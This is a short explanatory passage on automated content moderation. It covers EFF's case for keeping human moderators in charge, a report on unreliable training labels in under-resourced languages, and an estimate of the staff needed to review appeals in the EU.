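EFF recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, and that people decide appeals promptly after hearing the user's side. It also argues that lawmakers shouldn't mandate automated moderation. Part of its reasoning is that errors affect some users more than others. It cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate training labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few speakers of those languages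 as annotators. An audit that measured accuracy against the same labels would repeat their mistakes.

Having a person review every decision isn't necessarily safer, because reviewers can defer to the model, get tired or overlook rare violations. A company can also blame them for errors they had 10 seconds to catch. Human review helps most when the reviewer has evidence or time that the model didn't have, as is usually the case in an appeal. Users in the EU contested 165 million decisions in two years, or about 226,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, this would take roughly 3,400 full-time reviewers. Platforms could then give each appeal a proper review with less than half the staff needed to glance at every automated restriction.
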